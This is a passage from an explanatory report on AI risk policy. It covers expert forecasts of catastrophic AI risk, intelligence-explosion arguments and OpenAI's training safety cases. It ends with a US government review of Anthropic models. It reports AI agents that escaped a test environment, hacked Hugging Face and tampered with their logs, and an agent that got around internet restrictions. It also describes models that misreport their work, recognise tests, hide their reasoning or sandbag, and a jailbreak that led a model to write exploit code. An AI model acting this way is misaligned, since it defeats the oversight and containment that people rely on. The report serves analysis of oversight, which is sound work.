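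The case for waiting also depends on learning something from it. The 2014 pause lasted three years, and scientists still disagreed at the end of it. In the example, each year of waiting that settles nothing leads to 200 more expected deaths. A natural pandemic might also arrive during the wait, and those deaths would be irreversible too. Supporters of a pause can partly answer this objection by deciding in advance how long it will last and what researchers must find out. Earlier time limits have not held, however. The 60-day moratorium of 2012 lasted a year, and the 120 days set in 2025 became more than 14 months.

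### Measures that work on either estimate

A regulator can also look for a robust measure, one that does acceptably on every credible estimate even if it is not the best on any. In the original example, suppose the regulator permits the research only with strict containment, compulsory quarantine and outside inspections. These conditions reduce the benefit from 100 lives to 70 but cut the probability of a pandemic to one-fiftieth of the pessimistic estimate.

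| | Expected lives saved, pessimistic estimate | Expected lives saved, optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Permit without conditions | −1,900 | 100 |
| Permit with conditions | 30 | 70 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Permission with conditions beats a ban on both estimates, and on the optimistic one it saves only 30 fewer lives than permission without conditions. But this assumes that the conditions cut the risk by a factor of 50, the kind of assumption that Lipsitch and Inglesby called arbitrary in Fouchier's letter. If the conditions cut the risk only tenfold, permission with conditions loses 130 lives on the pessimistic estimate. The result also depends on which estimates the regulator considers. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figures, even a fiftyfold cut would leave 28,000 expected deaths a year.

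The regulator can reduce this problem by choosing conditions that inspectors can test. Inspectors could, for example, run quarantine drills or check how often samples leave a building with the wrong label. Requiring laboratories to report every laboratory infection would also be useful whichever side is right. Lipsitch and Inglesby say that laboratories in most countries under-report infections, and Fouchier wanted the government's assessors to measure how well each safety precaution works.

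## How far experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk

AI experts disagree about how a catastrophe could happen as well as how likely it is. Scientists who disagreed about flu research at least agreed that a disaster would begin with someone carrying the virus out of a laboratory.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, has tried to measure this disagreement. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views,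 even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers suspected that the two sides had not talked enough, or that the sceptics had never heard the case for worry made well. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results the following March in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers. It asked each person for the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

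Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

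The discussions caused little of even the small change in forecasts. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

Each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The worried group replied that survival also requires many things to go right, and that nobody knows how to solve "alignment", the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

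The institute chose these people because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the worried ones. The gap therefore shows how far apart informed people can be, but not how opinion divides across the field. Pooling the forecasts doesn't help much either, because the gap is so wide that the result depends heavily on the averaging method. The arithmetic mean of the two final medians is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean is less than 2 per cent.

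### What could be settled by 2030

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising, five of which are in the table. The column for the chance that the event happens gives the worried group's median first and the sceptics' second.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Worried group's risk forecast if it does, and if not | Sceptics' risk forecast if it does, and if not |
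|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| A technology that could cause human extinction is on the way | 40%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
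| American economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

The event in the first row was one of the best cruxes for both groups. If testers found these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold to 1 per cent, but the other group's would still be much higher, at 25 per cent. The sceptics also thought such a finding very unlikely. On average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

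A consistent forecaster's current forecast equals the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore see at most a one in ten chance of ever raising that forecast to 1 per cent. So a confident sceptic has to expect that new evidence will probably change their forecast little.

### Disagreements that rest on worldviews

The worried and sceptical groups both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the worried group putting the chance of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction and a collapse in human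 well-being, at 40 per cent and the sceptics putting it at 30 per cent.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to show which starting point is right.

This difference matters less to a regulator than it first appears. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a 20 per cent risk is about 1 in 350 a year, and a 0.12 per cent risk is about 1 in 64,000. Only the first exceeds the British limit of 1 in 1,000 for a worker's yearly risk of death. But even a 0.12 per cent risk to 8 billion people means almost 10 million expected deaths. Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, and one thought the right policies would be the same whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

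### Forecasts since 2023

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger panel of AI scientists, industry staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

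The panel's figures are easy to misread. The institute first reported a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. After criticism in the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected this to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the best match for events. An expert certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23 per cent if they expected some colleagues to see it differently.

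So far, many experts have underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) says that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

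The panel still expects the largest changes to be decades away. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. To count as artificial general intelligence, an AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

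The sceptics underestimated AI's capabilities, but they did not necessarily underestimate the danger. In the 2023 study, both groups expected AI to become good at coding by 2030, and that prospect hardly affected the sceptics' risk forecasts.

### How capable AI will become

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they learn mainly by predicting text, which in his view contains too little information about how the physical world works. Animals learn by watching and acting, and can then predict what their actions will do.

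Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are unreliable when a case differs too much from their training data, and that larger models will keep making such mistakes. He still supports regulation, and in 2023 he told the US Senate that he wanted a safety review of AI models like the FDA's before companies release them widely.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of what Marcus says. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, reports that AI systems still cheat on tasks, disobey instructions and misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

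But the same systems now complete some AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas systems in 2023 managed only tasks that took seconds. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. These are the company's own figures, and the share of code written by AI doesn't directly measure progress. This evidence doesn't refute LeCun, because writing software requires little understanding of the physical world. But an AI system could also attack computer networks without that understanding, which makes his argument less reassuring.

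### Whether people could lose control

LeCun also doubts that intelligent machines would want to take over. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people seek dominance because of how they evolved, and that a machine has no such drive unless someone builds it in. The usual reply is "instrumental convergence", the idea that resources and survival help with almost any goal, so even a system whose only goal is to finish its task has a reason to avoid being switched off first.

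Until recently this dispute was mostly theoretical. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cyber tests separately instead coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into the company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

The sceptics of 2023 said this kind of real-world demonstration would change their minds. It shows that agents can break out of a test environment in pursuit of a task without any evolved desire for power, but not that they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down. Chan and colleagues describe such survival as a danger from more capable systems.

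Some specialists have become much more worried. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Without a number, a regulator cannot tell whether "meaningful" means 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

### Misuse

A person could also use an AI model to cause a catastrophe deliberately. Some people clearly would, so experts disagree less about motives than about how much a model adds to what these people could already do.

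For cyberattacks, there are at least some real cases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. A few of the attacks succeeded.

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker, because it comes mainly from tests of knowledge and planning. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic thus voluntarily accepted the burden of proving the model safe.

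AI may help defenders too. Chan and colleagues think cyber defence might keep pace with attacks, because both happen mostly on computers. But a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. So even if AI speeds up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, the attacker could gain.

### How fast AI could improve

The 28 September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, is mainly about the speed of AI progress. They consider whether AI systems that do AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion", which would compress years of progress into months or less.

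As AI systems take over research, they add to the number of researchers. Once they match human experts and cost no more to run than today's systems, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would design better systems, which would do even more research. Anthropic says that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

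This loop speeds up only if research does not become harder too quickly. The paper measures this with *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and *r* is 1.5, the second takes about nine and a half months, and later ones keep getting shorter. With the same first doubling and an *r* of 0.5, the second takes two years and the third takes four.

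Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, argued for a low *r* in 2014. He said that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, so an AI that improves itself would slow down instead of taking off. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, *r* is 0.5 in this simple model. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, based on past AI progress, which contradict his argument. But those estimates come from limited data and measure efficiency, whereas Naam was writing about intelligence, which has no agreed unit.

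Other obstacles could slow progress even if *r* is high. Nobody knows whether larger models need proportionally larger experiments, but if they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, so ten generations in a row would take at least two and a half years unless AI finds faster methods.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Some see researchers' growing use of AI as the start of the loop, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. Better data could resolve this dispute, unlike those about worldview. Companies know how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and those figures would help to estimate *r*.

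### How this differs from a dispute about a drug or an aircraft part

There has never been an AI catastrophe of the kind in these forecasts, so experts have no past cases to study. That absence is also weak evidence about the risk from systems that did not exist a year ago. By contrast, the experts who argued about aducanumab had two large trials of the drug, and engineers who disagree about a valve can look up how often similar valves have failed.

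CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability can mislead. Suppose a die has a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. A regulator who is given both figures knows that looking at the unseen faces would narrow the range. But for AI catastrophe, the range that the evidence supports may be too wide to rule out much.

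AI systems also keep changing, so even a careful safety test may soon be out of date. Developers can improve a finished model without training a new one. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS became unreliable in a similar way, after the company gave the software more control over the plane.

Finally, many of the people who know these systems best work for the companies that sell them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company researchers know more, because they see models before release, or are too impressed by their own work.

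### The evidence dilemma

Governments therefore face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench poor rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. The European Union's AI Act illustrates the danger of acting early. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. This was a convenient measure of capability when lawmakers chose it, but it gets worse as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The European Commission can change the threshold, which limits the damage.

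Waiting has drawbacks too, and the 2023 study suggests that it may not bring experts much closer to agreement. Answering one of the best questions the participants could find would close about a twentieth of the gap by 2030. Several answers together might do more, but the study did not cover combinations. If Chan and colleagues are right about the speed of an intelligence explosion, a government that waits for clear signs of one may have only months to write a law.

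They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Companies would first have to report how much of their research AI performs, how fast their models improve and what goes wrong internally. These reports would be useful whether the sceptics or the worried experts are right. If the reports justified it, governments could then add stronger measures, such as limits on how fast capabilities may increase. The paper acknowledges that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

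A law of this kind must specify which findings would trigger the stronger measures. Those findings will be hard to define, because the worried participants of 2023 were waiting mainly for progress on alignment, while the sceptics were waiting for demonstrations of harm.

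## OpenAI's safety cases for training after the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026, OpenAI tried to write down which findings should stop the training of a model, after its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face. It borrowed the safety case, which Britain requires for offshore oil platforms.

### The attack and the pauses

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

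The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). So OpenAI's monitoring had failed as well as its containment.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

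On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training strengthens behaviour that scored well. The pause covered the training that prepares the latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

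More incidents followed, and by 16 September OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). On 20 September an agent in a training run got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The company said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

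OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the September pause, which OpenAI said did not cover this model. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the article at length. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further. Ordinary testing caught these problems because the model misbehaved where testers could see it.

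### What a case for a training run must cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

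The safety case has to cover three defences. The training should not teach bad behaviour, so staff and AI agents look for flawed tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. Containment should keep the model inside its test environment, and OpenAI wants to check this by having partly trained models try to break out. Monitoring should catch whatever gets past the other two. The agents' records go into storage that nobody can alter, which is sensible because the July agents tried to tamper with theirs.

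*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary by 卜, explains how the company is supposed to use the safety case. After the training team writes the case, someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team must respond to the dissent, whereas executives did not have to answer the two employees who emailed them before the attack.

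The dissenter is still an OpenAI employee, however. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this, and Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that they told the Wall Street Journal they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, an employee who fears being fired has a reason to soften a dissent.

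The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If each independently had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, three reviewers would miss it only one time in eight. But if each also independently blocked one safe run in ten, together they would block 27 per cent of safe runs. Because the three read the same document and work to the same release schedule, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so a fatal flaw would get past them more often than one time in eight. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff, so that veto power is not confined to one level of management.

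During a training run, the monitoring system sends urgent alerts to a person on call, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert within a set time. By contrast, American drug law before 1962 let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not respond in time. The weakness of OpenAI's system is that someone can acknowledge an alert without investigating it. OpenAI wants a monitor that misses very little, but such a monitor will raise many false alarms, which could lead a tired engineer to dismiss alerts without checking them.

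If someone finds a security hole that might invalidate a safety case reviewers have already approved, OpenAI should immediately activate a plan for pausing every affected run. Auditors should get enough access to check whether the case's claims are true. After a serious incident, OpenAI should quickly tell anyone affected outside the company, investigate the cause, and publish its findings and the changes it has made.

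In September OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. This fills part of the gap left by guidelines that covered only training. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. It also says the responsible approach is to train them without live internet access.

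### How this differs from a full safety-case regime

| | British offshore platforms | OpenAI's training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the case | A public regulator | OpenAI's senior leaders |
| Acceptable risk | As low as reasonably practicable, below a fixed upper limit | Protections that OpenAI judges sufficient |
| What outsiders see | The regulator sees the whole case, the public very little | Invited assessors see selected material, and the public sees reports |
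| If the reviewers reject the case | The law forbids the operator to run the platform | OpenAI's own rules stop the run |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, called for the developer to write the case, an independent third party to review it, and a board or regulator to make the decision. The reviewer would presume that the system was unsafe unless the argument showed otherwise. OpenAI's guidelines put a similar burden on the training team, but executives of the same company decide whether the team has met it, with oversight from a committee of the board. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, whose advice its leadership "can approve or reject" under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The new vetoes are stronger because a head of safety who objects can stop a run.

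OpenAI's standard of acceptable risk is vaguer than the British one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the test in the November account is whether protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about a run and still disagree about whether its safeguards are sufficient. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas an oil company cannot ask for a weaker standard on the grounds that a neighbouring platform is dangerous. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

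Buhl and colleagues sketch what a clear limit might be: the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the case would have to rest almost entirely on argument. The limit is also strict compared with what experts believe about AI as a whole. The median sceptic's forecast in the 2023 study, about 1 in 64,000 a year, is more than 150 times the limit, even though it is for a far worse event. That forecast covers every AI system in the world, and a single one may contribute very little to it, but a reviewer who agreed with the sceptics still could not assume that a leading model meets the limit.

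Outsiders will see some of OpenAI's evidence. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms given to Apollo, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

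These terms are better than no disclosure, and the public may learn more about OpenAI's training than it has ever learned about a North Sea platform. But the British regulator doesn't need an invitation, and no other party edits its objections. thezvi also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, and these agreements don't provide it.

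A rejected safety case binds OpenAI only as long as the company follows its own rules. The pauses and the shelved model are evidence that it will accept delays even while rivals release models, but they don't show what it would do if a pause threatened its survival. Some American states want an outside authority with the power to intervene. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards, and California has sued the company over 80 incidents that the state calls a loss of control.

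### What the research has left out

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most work on AI safety cases uses the term without following the established methods. They work on safety assurance at the University of York, so they have a professional interest in those methods, but their examples are specific.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to when AI safety cases begin. In the older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is scrapped. AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases for finished models awaiting release, which argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and that tests are only one of many steps. For an AI model, those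 decisions might include changing the training so that the model never learns much about biological weapons, or refusing to build a design whose reasoning nobody can follow.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published template cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. Another paper implies that a developer's organisation and safety culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, because the harder a system is to understand, the more its safety depends on the people around it. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed warnings before the attack, which supports this view.

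OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism. They apply during training, when the company can still change the model, and they make named leaders responsible for each run. But a separate case for reinforcement learning could miss dangers that arise from how the stages interact, an objection Feakins and colleagues make to an earlier proposal for a "pretraining safety case". For instance, a behaviour might look harmless in a sealed training environment and become dangerous once employees connect the model to their own files. The stage reviews OpenAI described in November will help only if each one re-examines the previous one's assumptions.

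The July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, also made it much harder to argue that models like these could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. Buhl and colleagues thought that early AI safety cases could rest on this kind of inability argument. A case for these models now has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

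### When the model recognises the test

The evidence that a model will behave well comes largely from behavioural tests, and a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company, has warned that the latest models may aim for a good score on alignment tests and then act quite differently in real use (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

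Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is a rule-breaker, and that a rule-breaker would misbehave in one test task out of 100. If the model completes 1,000 tasks without breaking a rule, the probability that it is a rule-breaker falls to about 1 in 200,000. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rule-breaker would recognise every test and behave itself. After the same 1,000 tasks, the probability is still about 2 per cent, and another million tasks would not reduce it, because a rule-breaker that recognises every test would pass those too.

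In the oil platform example, the engineers could correct their misleading valve tests by making them more realistic. Realism helps with AI models too, but a more capable model may be better at noticing small differences between a test and real work. Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. The July agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, apparently to find out how the test would score them. Behaviour in real use may therefore differ from what testers observe, but they cannot assume it will always be worse.

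As part of its response, OpenAI requires developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read sentences such as "this looks like a test". OpenAI does not let its automated graders see this reasoning during training, because a model that lost points for suspicious thoughts might learn to hide them without changing its behaviour.

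This works only while the written reasoning is honest. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that, according to sources who spoke to the news site Axios, some unreleased models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or writing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. The sources are anonymous and the report gives no figures, so the claim is a reason for concern more than a finding. If it is right, a low count of models that recognise tests could mean either that few models recognise them or that few reveal it in their written reasoning.

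OpenAI's stronger reply is that it relies heavily on isolating the model during research, as well as on the model's good behaviour. The company accepts in its November account that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A machine with no internet connection limits what a model can do, whether or not the model knows that someone is watching, so evidence about the isolation is better than evidence about the model's intentions. But OpenAI tests the isolation partly by asking its strongest models to break out, and a model could conceal an escape route by pretending to fail. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, among the risks the company still has to learn to measure. Human attackers and models from other developers could test the isolation without this conflict of interest. Isolation also protects people only until release, because a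 useful model then has to connect to other systems.

thezvi suggests counting an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up. Attempts are likely to be more common than successful escapes, so this would give reviewers more evidence, although a model that conceals its reasoning could conceal some attempts as well.

Apollo's assessment will test the reply by examining four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Models that can recognise tests undermine the second claim most directly. The third draws on real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but finding no such behaviour there means little unless the fourth claim is also true.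 The researchers whom OpenAI fired had warned about new model designs that could make reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI agrees that it must remain possible to monitor models, and says this will require an industry-wide commitment.

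## Government review of Claude Fable 5 and the case for licensing AI models

OpenAI's own leaders decide whether its training runs may go ahead. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, the US government overrode a developer on a similar decision. It ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them worldwide for about 18 days. Supporters of licensing want a regulator to be able to block a model before release, much as the FDA can keep a drug off the market.

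### The executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, a developer could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set this period at 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities.

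Officials may not treat the order's section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence. But the order left intact every power agencies already had under other laws, including the power to control exports, and it gave companies no rights they could enforce in court.

### Withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack and answers that appear to give it.

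At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could use either model. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

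The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

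Both sides could accept these results and still reach opposite conclusions by applying different tests. If a model is too dangerous whenever someone can trick it into writing an exploit, Fable 5 failed, but so did eight models already in use. If a model is too dangerous only when the trick gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, Anthropic's evidence indicates that Fable 5 passed. The government did not say publicly which test it applied.

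On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

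CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI's Sam Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

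### The legal power and the missing test

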